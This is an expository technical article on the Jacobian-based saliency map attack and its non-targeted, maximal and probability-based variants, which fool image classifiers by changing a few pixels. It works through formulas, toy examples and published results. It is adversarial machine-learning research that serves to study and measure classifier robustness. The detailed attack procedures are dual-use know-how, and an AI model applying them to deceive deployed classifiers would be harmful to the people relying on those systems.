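# Variants of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack: non-targeted, maximal, weighted and Taylor versions

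## The original attack and its search over pairs of pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a method for making an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a small number of pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) and tested it on handwritten digits. At each step, the attack ranks pixels by a score computed from the classifier's gradients, sets the two highest-scoring ones to full brightness, and runs the classifier again on the altered image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on few-pixel attacks, lists JSMA among the greedy methods researchers first used to find images that fool a classifier with only a few changed pixels.

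Several later attacks keep this basic step and change one part of it. Some accept any wrong class, whereas JSMA targets a particular one. Some darken pixels as well as brightening them, and others add weights to the score. The papers introducing these variants measure the gains against the original attack, so the comparison depends on the original's exact procedure, its stopping rule and what it counts as a change.

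### Basic terms

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up an image, called components, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 components, one per pixel, while a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each component ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

For an image $x$, the classifier first computes a raw score $Z_k(x)$ for every class $k$. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

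$$F_k(x) = \frac{e^{Z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, although it resembles a valid input to a human. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, the target class $t$. A non-targeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any class other than the true one, $y$. JSMA is targeted. It is also a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker does not need the training data.

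White-box access matters because the attack uses derivatives. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every input component. For a classifier with ten classes and 784 input components, it has 7,840 entries, each giving the rate at which one class output changes as one component increases. Training also uses derivatives, but those describe how the training error depends on the network's weights, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and varies the image.

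Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Its output was 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply between those points and is nearly flat close to 0. An attacker who knows the derivative can therefore tell where a small change to the input will flip the output and where it will have almost no effect.

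The last term, the L0 distance, measures how much the attack changes an image. It is the number of positions at which two images differ, regardless of the size of each difference. A few white specks on a black background therefore give a small L0 distance even though anyone can see them, while faint noise over the whole picture gives a very large one.

### The score for a single component

To turn an image into an example of class $t$, the attacker wants the output for $t$ to rise and the outputs for the other classes to fall. JSMA measures both effects for each component $i$:

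$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the effect on the target class of brightening the component, and $\beta$ is the combined effect on all the other classes. The saliency score is

$$S(i) = \begin{cases} \alpha_i \, |\beta_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

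A component with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -3$ scores 6. If $\beta$ were +3, the score would be 0, because brightening the component would also increase the combined output of the competing classes.

Very few components meet both conditions. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attribute this to $\beta$, the summed gradient over all the non-target classes, which often fails its condition and sets the score to zero. With ten digits, $\beta$ adds up nine derivatives, and digits share strokes. A pixel on the upper curve of a 3 may also support an 8 or a 9, so brightening it can raise the outputs for all three. The arithmetic allows this because Papernot and colleagues write the score with probabilities but compute it from the logits, which need not sum to a constant.

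### The score for a pair

The remedy was to score components two at a time. For a pair $(p, q)$ the attack adds up the effects before it applies the conditions:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \alpha_p + \alpha_q, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \beta_p + \beta_q$$

The pair's score is $\alpha_{pq}\,|\beta_{pq}|$ if $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$, and 0 otherwise. Because these conditions apply to the pair, a pixel that would fail them alone can still be chosen if the other pixel compensates.

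A component $p$ with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = +1$ fails alone because its $\beta$ is positive. A component $q$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -4$ has a weaker effect on the target class, but it qualifies alone and scores 4. Together they have $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = -3$, so the pair scores 12.

A small hypothetical classifier illustrates the consequence. It has three classes, two input components $p$ and $q$, and linear logits, so its derivatives are constant. Both components start at 0, where the logits are 6 for the true class, 1 for the target and 0 for the third class. Fully brightening $p$ adds 3 to the target logit, subtracts 1 from the true class's logit and adds 2 to the third. Fully brightening $q$ adds 1 to the target logit, subtracts 3 from the true class's logit and subtracts 1 from the third. These changes give the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values above.

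A search over single components picks $q$, which leaves the logits at 3, 2 and −1, so the true class still has the highest logit. The only component left is $p$, whose score is 0, so the search cannot continue. A search over pairs brightens both components at once, which changes the logits to 2, 5 and 1. The target class now has the highest logit, and its probability has risen from under 1% to about 94%.

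Papernot and colleagues give an example of two components, neither of which qualifies, one with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ and the other with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$. Adding a third component $u$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -2$, shows another property of the definition.

| Components brightened | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $p_2$ | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
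| $u$ | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| $p_1$ and $p_2$ | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| $p_1$ and $u$ | 7 | −1.9 | 13.3 |
| $p_2$ and $u$ | 1.5 | −8 | 12 |

Only $u$ qualifies alone, so a single-component search would choose it first, but the first pair chosen by the pair search does not include it. Because the score multiplies two sums, a pair can score highest when one component is strong on $\alpha$ and the other is strong on $\beta$, even if neither would qualify alone.

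The attack could in principle change more than two pixels at a time. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups but set them aside because the number of combinations grows with the size of the group. An image with 784 pixels already has 306,936 pairs, and searching over pairs is the main obstacle to running JSMA on large images.

### The loop and its budget

The attack starts with the unaltered image and a search domain, the set of components it may still change. It then repeats the following steps.

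1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Compute $\alpha_{pq}$ and $\beta_{pq}$ for every pair in the search domain, and choose the qualifying pair with the highest score.
3. Raise both components by a fixed amount $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the value that Papernot and colleagues chose, both components land on the maximum of 1 whatever their earlier value. This is what it means to saturate them.
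4. Remove the saturated components from the search domain.
5. Run the classifier on the new image, and stop with a success if its answer is $t$.
6. Stop with a failure if the number of steps has reached a fixed cap or the search domain is empty. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack has to recompute the gradients at each step, because in a real network they change with the image. It never undoes a step, and Papernot and colleagues call it "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking".

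JSMA uses full saturation because smaller values of $\theta$ led to more changed pixels in trials. This makes its predictions less accurate, since a derivative describes the effect of a very small change and moving a component from 0 to 1 is the largest change available. JSMA checks only whether the answer has become $t$, not whether a step had the predicted effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well gradients predict the effect of a full pixel change on the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. On nine classifiers of small colour photographs, all trained to resist attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual change was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five classifiers of larger photographs, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. These measurements come from the middle of a different search, so they do not give an error rate for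 JSMA, but any attack of this kind that relies on gradients and takes every step unchecked has the same weakness.

The cap on the number of steps follows from a budget, the largest share of components that the attack may change before it counts as failed. If the image has $n$ components and the budget is $\Upsilon$ percent, then

$$\text{maximum steps} = \left\lfloor \frac{n \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

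where the 2 in the denominator is there because each step uses up two components, and the brackets mean rounding down. Papernot and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each with 784 components. Their budget was 14.5%, which gives 56.84 and so 56 steps. Fifty-six steps change at most 112 components, or 14.29% of the image, so rounding makes the real limit slightly tighter than the stated one.

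*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same cap when it also attacks CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 components, and the paper sets the budget to 3.7% because this again gives 56 steps. Its pseudocode for the newer attacks also leaves components that are already at the maximum out of the search domain from the start. In the 2015 pseudocode, the domain begins with every pixel and shrinks only after a change, so a step can in principle select a pixel that is already white.

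### The first results, from 2015

The original test attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, that was 99.41% accurate on the MNIST test images. Papernot and colleagues first took one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded.

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. Each image was attacked nine times, once for each wrong digit, for a total of 270,000 attempts under the 14.5% budget. The success rate was 97.10% and hardly differed between the three sets. Successful attempts each took less than a second and changed 4.02% of the components on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels, which corresponds to roughly 16 steps.

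The 4.02% average covers only successful attempts. The reported average over all attempts was 4.44%, a small difference because fewer than 3 in 100 failed. Another experiment darkened pixels instead, setting the chosen ones to 0. It reversed both conditions, so a pair qualified when $\alpha$ was negative and $\beta$ was positive. This version succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, but the successful ones changed an average of just 3.62% of the pixels. That average alone would suggest that darkening needs fewer changes. If the same limit on changed pixels applied and every failure reached it, the average over all attempts would be about 7.4%. An average over successes can fall simply because it excludes the hard cases, so an L0 figure is of little use without the success rate.

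The difficulty of an attack depended on the digits involved. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. Pairs of digits that needed many changes needed most of them to leave the original class, and reaching the target afterwards took similar effort across pairs.

The authors also tested whether people could still read the altered digits, using 349 participants on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits. When the attack fully saturated less than 14.29% of the pixels, they named 90% correctly, compared with 71% above that threshold. The threshold equals the 112 pixels that the cap allows. This partly justifies the budget for MNIST, because an image altered beyond it often no longer clearly shows the original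 digit. The experiment does not justify a budget for colour photographs.

JSMA has not reached a 97% success rate on every classifier of the same design. When Combey and colleagues ran it with the same budget on their own LeNet-5, it succeeded on 87.34% of attempts on the test images, and the successful attempts changed 44.63 components on average, against about 32 in 2015. Their network had 99.98% accuracy on its training images, compared with 98.93% for the 2015 network. On a second network with slightly lower accuracy, they obtained 96.7% over the first 1,000 test images. The choice of classifier alone can therefore change the success rate by about ten percentage points. This makes a later attack's success rate much more informative when compared with JSMA's rate on the same classifier than with the 97% from 2015.

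The budget also affects the success rate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran JSMA on their own MNIST classifier and counted an attempt as successful however many pixels it changed. With the hardest of the nine target digits for each image, the logit version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time but changed 180 pixels on average. An attempt that changed that many pixels would count as a failure under the 56-step cap.

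### Counting channels and counting pixels

On MNIST each pixel is a single component, so the L0 distance is unambiguous. On colour images, JSMA treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel as separate components and may saturate one without changing the other two. Carlini and Wagner point out that its L0 distance then includes every changed channel, so a pixel with all three channels changed adds 3.

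Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. They do not consider an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another a meaningful threat, though they evaluate under both conventions when comparing their attack with JSMA. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adopt the same rule and call pixel sparsity more meaningful than feature sparsity. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also distinguishes element-wise attacks, which select individual channel values, from pixel-wise ones.

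Readers can convert a count of changed components into a count of changed pixels only if a paper also reports where the changes fell. If an attack changes $c$ components of a colour image, the number of changed pixels can range from $c/3$, when all three components of each affected pixel change, to $c$, when no two changes share a pixel. On CIFAR-10 the cap of 56 steps allows 112 changed components, or 3.6% of the 3,072 in an image. These could fall in as few as 38 pixels or as many as 112, which is between 3.7% and 10.9% of the image's 1,024 pixels. Combey and colleagues report that JSMA changed 46.13 components on average in its successful attempts on the CIFAR-10 test images, which could correspond to an average of about 15 to 46 pixels.

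The convention also affects which changes the attacker can make. Under a pixel budget, once one channel of a pixel has changed, changing the other two uses up no more of the budget, so an attack designed for that budget will use all three. JSMA counts each channel separately and gains nothing by keeping its changes in the same pixels. Current tests of few-pixel attacks set the budget in whole pixels and let each chosen pixel take any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* sets a budget of 20 pixels, or up to 60 components, for attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifiers. JSMA's average of 46 components is below 60, but if those components lie in 46 different pixels, the attack has changed more than twice as many pixels as the budget allows.

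## Scores built on logits and scores built on probabilities

Papernot and colleagues computed the saliency score from the logits $Z$, but some later versions of the attack differentiate the probabilities $F$ instead. Carlini and Wagner called the two versions JSMA-Z and JSMA-F, where the hyphen is not a minus sign. Wiyatno and Xu use a plus sign for attacks that brighten components and a minus sign for attacks that darken them, so in their notation the same two attacks are JSMA+Z and JSMA+F.

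Accounts differ on where the probability version came from. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, credits it to Carlini and Wagner. Carlini and Wagner attribute it to JSMA's creators, who confirmed to them that they had switched from $Z$ to $F$ when attacking networks protected by a particular defence.

Logits and probabilities rank the classes in the same order, but choosing one over the other changes which pixels the attack picks. In some tests, the choice nearly triples the number of pixels the attack needs.

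### With probabilities, two conditions become one

The probabilities sum to 1 for every image. If brightening a component raises the target's probability, the other probabilities together must fall by the same amount. In terms of derivatives,

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_i} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta_i = -\alpha_i.$$

The condition $\alpha > 0$ now implies $\beta < 0$, and the score $\alpha|\beta|$ is $\alpha^2$. For a pair, the score is $(\alpha_p + \alpha_q)^2$, provided the sum is positive. The two components with the largest derivatives give the largest sum, so the attack can find the best pair by sorting the derivatives instead of scoring every pair.

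With probabilities, any component that fails the second condition also fails the first, so no component needs a partner only to offset an unfavorable $\beta$. The example Papernot and colleagues gave to motivate pairs, a component with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, cannot occur, because $\alpha = 5$ would require $\beta = -5$.

A single-component search fails on the small three-class classifier when it uses logits, but succeeds when it uses the probabilities $F$. At the starting image, the derivative of $F_t$ is nearly the same for $p$ and $q$, about 0.026, because each component reduces the gap between the target and the true class by 4. Both components therefore qualify, including $p$, which failed alone on logits. After the search brightens one, the other still qualifies, so the search reaches the target class in two steps.

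### What else enters the logit score

Logits have no fixed sum, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can vary separately, and part of that variation has no bearing on the prediction. Suppose a second classifier has the logits $Z_k(x) + c(x)$, with the same function $c$ added for every class. In the softmax, $e^{c(x)}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The two classifiers give identical probabilities for every image, but their logits have different derivatives. If $c$ has slope $g$ with respect to a component and there are $K$ classes, then

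$$\alpha' = \alpha + g, \qquad \beta' = \beta + (K-1)\,g.$$

The table applies this to a component with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$ in a ten-class problem.

| Common slope $g$ | $\alpha'$ | $\beta'$ | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 0 (rejected) |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −2.8 | 2.24 |

The classifiers in all three rows produce identical probabilities and have the same probability score.

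The general case is just as short. Let $m$ be the average slope of all $K$ logits, and let $a = \alpha - m$ be the target's slope relative to that average. Whenever a component qualifies, its logit score is

$$(a + m)\,\bigl(a - (K-1)\,m\bigr).$$

If $m = 0$, the logit score is $a^2$, much like the probability score. The common part $m$ cancels in the softmax, but the second factor of the logit score multiplies it by $K-1$, so when $m$ is positive in a ten-class problem, a component qualifies only if $a > 9m$.

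Training does not remove this common part. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so $m$ does not affect it. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the weights that connect a given feature to the ten outputs sum to zero, so the sum of those weights stays at its random starting value. The slope $m$ therefore partly reflects the network's random initialisation. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, would reduce the effect.

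Another weakness Carlini and Wagner identified is that the logit score treats a change in any class as equally important. A rise from −100 to −90 in a class's logit leaves its probability practically zero, while a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading logit greatly changes the output, but the score counts both as a change of 10. A pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15 therefore fails the test on $\beta$, even though the least likely class would remain very unlikely. Carlini and Wagner called it "perhaps surprising" that the logit version works on ordinary networks.

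The probability version weights each class by its probability, because the derivative of $F_t$ is $F_t$ times the difference between the target logit's slope and the probability-weighted average slope of all logits. When the classifier is nearly certain of the true class, that average is close to the slope of the true class's logit. The attack then ranks pixels by how much faster they raise the target's logit than the true class's.

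### The case for logits

Papernot and colleagues chose the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which they found made the saliency map less accurate. The very small derivatives come from the factor $F_t$, which is close to 0 when the classifier is confident in the true class. Every derivative of $F_t$ then shrinks in proportion. Carlini and Wagner tested a loss function whose gradient follows $F_t$ and measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

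Small derivatives harm JSMA only when they make the scores too small for the computer to store. Within a step, $F_t$ is the same for every component, so it scales all the scores without changing their order. But the probability score squares the derivative, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, so the first scores become zero when the target's logit is roughly 50 below the largest logit.

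Ordinary classifiers of small images are usually far from that point, but defensive distillation can push them past it. This defence trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, and divides the logits by a constant, the temperature $T$, during training. The division stops once training ends, which leaves the logits about $T$ times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit norm of 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$. In Wiyatno and Xu's MNIST test on distilled networks, attacks using $F$ fooled only 0.1% of images because the gradients vanished, while attacks using $Z$ fooled at least 98.7%. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, had reported that JSMA failed on distilled networks whether it used $F$ or $Z$.

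### How many changes each version needs

Wiyatno and Xu also compared the two outputs on networks distilled at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged and gives no protection. They attacked every correctly classified test image with no limit on steps. For targeted attacks, they counted only the wrong class that took the fewest steps to reach.

The comparison includes two attacks without a chosen target. NT-JSMA (non-targeted JSMA) lowers the score of the true class, and M-JSMA (maximal JSMA) picks the best pair of pixels over all classes and both directions of change. The table gives the mean L0 distance for M-JSMA and for the brightening versions of JSMA and NT-JSMA. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small grey images of clothing.

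| Attack | MNIST, $F$ | MNIST, $Z$ | Fashion-MNIST, $F$ | Fashion-MNIST, $Z$ | CIFAR-10, $F$ | CIFAR-10, $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 17.9 | 52.0 | 17.5 | 45.1 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| NT-JSMA | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

Success rates were at or near 100%, so the averages cover almost the same images. Switching from $F$ to $Z$ multiplied the targeted attack's changes by 2.6 to 2.9 and increased those of the other two attacks by 4% to 35%.

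One possible explanation is how the true class enters the score. At the start of an attack, the true class holds nearly all the probability, and its logit has to fall relative to the target's. In the targeted logit score, the true class is only one of the nine terms in $\beta$, so a pair can score well by suppressing the other eight classes, which were unlikely to be predicted anyway. In NT-JSMA, the true class's slope is a separate factor, and a rise in any other class can end the attack. M-JSMA can choose the same non-targeted pairs. This hypothesis fits the table, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

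Carlini and Wagner's earlier test is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. It used the same MNIST network design and also set no limit on changes. The table shows the mean L0 distance for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

| Target class | MNIST, $F$ | MNIST, $Z$ | CIFAR-10, $F$ | CIFAR-10, $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 17 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Random | 45 | 56 | 110 | 58 |
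| Hardest | 100 | 180 | 240 | 150 |

On MNIST the probability version again needed fewer changes, but with the easiest target the difference was 3 pixels, compared with 34 in Wiyatno and Xu's test. On CIFAR-10 the logit version needed fewer changes, and with a random target the probability version needed almost twice as many.

Another possible explanation is that the logit runs recorded results for a typical target instead of the easiest one, which would account for most of the gap. On MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu's 17.9 for $F$ is close to Carlini and Wagner's result for the easiest target, and Wiyatno and Xu's 52.0 for $Z$ is close to Carlini and Wagner's result for a random target. The CIFAR-10 figures do not match in the same way, so this explanation is also only a possibility.

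Using logits can also lower the success rates of the maximal and non-targeted attacks. Combey and colleagues attacked a 43-class traffic sign classifier, using 1,000 test images and changing a fixed 1% of the components. M-JSMA succeeded on 77% of the images with probabilities and 37% with logits, while NT-JSMA succeeded on 75.3% with probabilities and 65.9% with logits. When they raised the share of changed components to 5%, M-JSMA reached 100% with probabilities and 83.5% with logits.

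The number of classes may matter here, since $\beta$ counts a slope shared by all the logits 42 times when there are 43 classes. M-JSMA also compares scores across classes. A score built on $F_t$ is tiny for a class with almost no probability, but a logit score is not scaled by that probability, so the attack may use steps on classes that are too far behind to become the predicted class.

### Which output the CleverHans baseline uses

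Later papers usually compare their attacks with an existing implementation of JSMA. Combey and colleagues used the one in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, so the meaning of their comparison depends on whether that code differentiates logits or probabilities. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) defines the score with a generic model output $f$, which could be either.

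One release of the source code, which carries notices of removals due in April and July 2019, implements JSMA as JSMA+Z. It computes the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the image and builds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from those gradients. It applies the softmax only to check whether the predicted class is the target.

An earlier release of CleverHans had two implementations of the attack. The optional one differentiated the probabilities, and a later release removed it. The technical report warns against comparing results from different major versions of the library, and for JSMA the saliency score itself could differ between versions.

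Combey and colleagues define their baseline with logits, which matches the later code, so they most likely compared their attacks with JSMA+Z. Their weighted attack multiplies each competing class's logit gradient by that class's probability, which restores some of the weighting in JSMA+F. An attack that improves on their baseline may therefore not improve on JSMA+F.

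## Attacks with no chosen class and with pixels moved both ways

JSMA needs a target class, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need to aim for a hard target. Papernot and colleagues listed this weaker goal as "misclassification" in 2015, but built JSMA for a chosen class.

Wiyatno and Xu's NT-JSMA does not require a target class. Their M-JSMA also removes the need to choose beforehand whether to brighten or darken pixels. AJSMA, from another group, keeps the target class but can increase or decrease each input component.

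### NT-JSMA

NT-JSMA applies the pair score to the true class $y$ and reverses its conditions. For a pair $(p,q)$ that the attack would brighten,

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and the score is $|\alpha_{pq}|\,\beta_{pq}$ if $\alpha_{pq} < 0$ and $\beta_{pq} > 0$, and 0 otherwise. A pair qualifies when brightening it lowers the output for the true class and raises the combined output of the others. This version is NT-JSMA+F, and replacing $F$ with $Z$ gives NT-JSMA+Z. The darkening versions, NT-JSMA-F and NT-JSMA-Z, require $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$. The loop is JSMA's, except that it stops with a success as soon as the classifier returns any class other than $y$.

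When the attack uses probabilities, $\beta = -\alpha$ here too, so NT-JSMA+F brightens the two components that reduce the true class's probability fastest, regardless of which wrong class gains.

An attacker could also drop the target by running JSMA once for every wrong class and keeping the successful run that changes the fewest pixels. That takes nine runs for a digit classifier and 42 for a classifier with 43 classes, while NT-JSMA needs one. The two methods can also change different pixels, because each targeted run works towards the same class at every step. A hypothetical classifier with linear logits shows the difference. Its input has four black components, and the logits of the true class $y$ and the wrong classes $a$ and $b$ start at 5.5, 0 and 0.

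| Component brightened | Change in $Z_y$ | Change in $Z_a$ | Change in $Z_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ or $q$ | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| $r$ or $s$ | −0.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

For NT-JSMA+Z, the pair $(p,q)$ scores 6, with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 6$. The pair $(r,s)$ scores 5, and a mixed pair scores 5.5. The attack therefore brightens $p$ and $q$ first, which leaves the logits at 4.5, 3 and 3, and then has to brighten $r$ and $s as well. A targeted attack aimed at class $a$ rejects $(p,q)$ because brightening that pair raises $b$ by more than it lowers $y$. It brightens $(r,s)$ first, which moves the logits to 4.5, 5 and 0. It therefore succeeds after changing two components, while NT-JSMA needs four. Using probabilities instead of logits doesn't change either attack's first choice.

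NT-JSMA does worse here because its score adds up the gains of all the wrong classes, although only one of them has to overtake the true class. It can do better when targeted runs waste steps on suppressing classes that were never close to being predicted. A targeted run also continues if the image is classified as a wrong class other than its target, whereas NT-JSMA stops there. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests with probabilities, the targeted run with the fewest changes needed slightly fewer than NT-JSMA.

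### M-JSMA step by step

M-JSMA combines the brightening and darkening versions of both JSMA and NT-JSMA. The review by Wiyatno and colleagues gives the clearest listing of the algorithm. The attacker sets a step size $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and a bound $\epsilon$ on how far any component may move from its original value.

1. Start with the unaltered image. Put every component in the search domain, and create a history vector $\eta$ with one entry per component, all zero.
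2. Continue while the classifier still returns $y$, the number of steps is below the cap and at least two components remain in the domain.
3. Compute the Jacobian at the current image, and set the best score so far, $\gamma$, to 0.
4. For every pair in the domain and every class $t$, including the true one, compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for class $t$. If $-\alpha\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$, store the pair and make $-\alpha\beta$ the new $\gamma$.
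5. For each pair stored, set the signed step $\theta'$ to $\operatorname{sign}(\alpha)\,\theta$ if $t$ is a wrong class, or to $-\operatorname{sign}(\alpha)\,\theta$ if $t$ is the true class.
6. Once the search over pairs and classes is complete, add $\theta'$ to both components of the best pair, and clip the results.
7. Remove a component from the domain if it is now at 0 or 1, or if its entry in $\eta$ equals $-\theta'$.
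8. Write $\theta'$ into $\eta$ for both components, and return to step 2.

The product $-\alpha\beta$ is positive exactly when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs, so one comparison replaces the separate conditions for brightening and darkening. The sign of $\alpha$ then determines whether to brighten or darken.

| Class $t$ | Sign of $\alpha$ | Move | Attack with the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
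| Wrong | + | Brighten | JSMA+ |
| Wrong | − | Darken | JSMA− |
| True | − | Brighten | NT-JSMA+ |
| True | + | Darken | NT-JSMA− |

The attack moves the pair in the direction that raises the class's output if the class is wrong, and lowers it if the class is the true one. On an MNIST image with all its pixels in the domain, a step compares about 3.07 million products, ten times as many as a JSMA step.

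The listing in Wiyatno and Xu's 2018 note differs in one line, which ends the attack if no pair scores above 0. The note prints M-JSMA as a copy of JSMA with the omitted parts in red, so the listing is easy to misread without colour, when the old conditions $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$ seem to still apply. Code that kept these conditions would not cover the second and third rows of the table.

### A pair that only darkening can use

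Suppose two components $p$ and $q$ belong to a bright stroke and both start at 1. The classifier has linear logits, which start at 6 for the true class $y$, 2 for class $a$ and 1 for class $b$. The slopes of these three logits are 3, −1 and 0 with respect to $p$, and 2, −2 and 1 with respect to $q$. The slopes for the pair add up to 5, −3 and 1.

| Class $t$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $-\alpha\beta$ | Move |
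|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 5 | −2 | 10 | Darken |
| $a$ | −3 | 6 | 18 | Darken |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | −2 | None |

NT-JSMA+Z rejects this pair because brightening it would strengthen the true class. It would reject the pair even if the components had room to brighten. M-JSMA's best score, 18, comes from class $a$. Since $a$ is a wrong class and its $\alpha$ is negative, M-JSMA lowers both components to 0. The logits become 1, 5 and 0, and the classifier's prediction changes from $y$ to $a$, each with 98% probability.

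M-JSMA makes the same move when it uses probabilities, but its best score comes from the true class. Darkening the pair raises the probabilities of both $a$ and $b$, and the true class's probability falls by as much as those two rise combined, so its derivative is the largest in absolute value. In general, when the score uses probabilities, a wrong class can have the best score for a pair only if the probability of some other wrong class changes in the opposite direction.

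With four or more classes, M-JSMA can choose a step that is expected to raise the probability of the true class $y$. If brightening a pair changes the probabilities at rates of +5 for $a$, +2 for $y$ and −3.5 for each of two other classes, $a$ has the highest score, 25, and the attack brightens the pair. The step still narrows the gap between $a$ and $y$, because the class with the highest score always has the largest rate of change.

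### Clipping and the history vector

The clipping function keeps a component within the valid range and within $\epsilon$ of its original value $x_i$:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_\epsilon(x'_i) = \min\{1,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ only the valid range matters. A smaller $\epsilon$ limits how visible each change can be.

Without the history vector, M-JSMA could alternately brighten and darken the same component indefinitely, which one-way attacks cannot do. The vector records the last direction in which each component moved. Suppose a component starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The attack first brightens it to 0.6 and records +0.1. If a later step darkens it back to 0.5, the attack removes the component from the domain because the new direction is opposite to the recorded one.

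The attack makes the move before it checks the record, so it allows one reversal and then fixes the component at its new value. In this example, the component ends at its original value and adds nothing to the L0 distance, but the attack has used parts of two steps on it and can no longer change it.

At $\theta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the history vector has no effect, because every selected component reaches 0 or 1 and leaves the domain immediately. Wiyatno and Xu's main comparison used these settings, so the vector did not affect its results. It could have affected their second comparison, which used $\theta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

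With those smaller values, the attack can get stuck if it follows the published listing. A black component that has been brightened five times is at 0.5, the most that $\epsilon$ allows. It stays in the domain because it is at neither 0 nor 1 and has not reversed. If both components of the best pair are at this limit, the next step leaves the image and the Jacobian unchanged, so the attack selects the same pair until it reaches the step limit. Wiyatno and colleagues mention that the saturation test can use the $\epsilon$ bounds instead of 0 and 1, which would remove such components and prevent the loop.

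### Three hard cases for the maximal search

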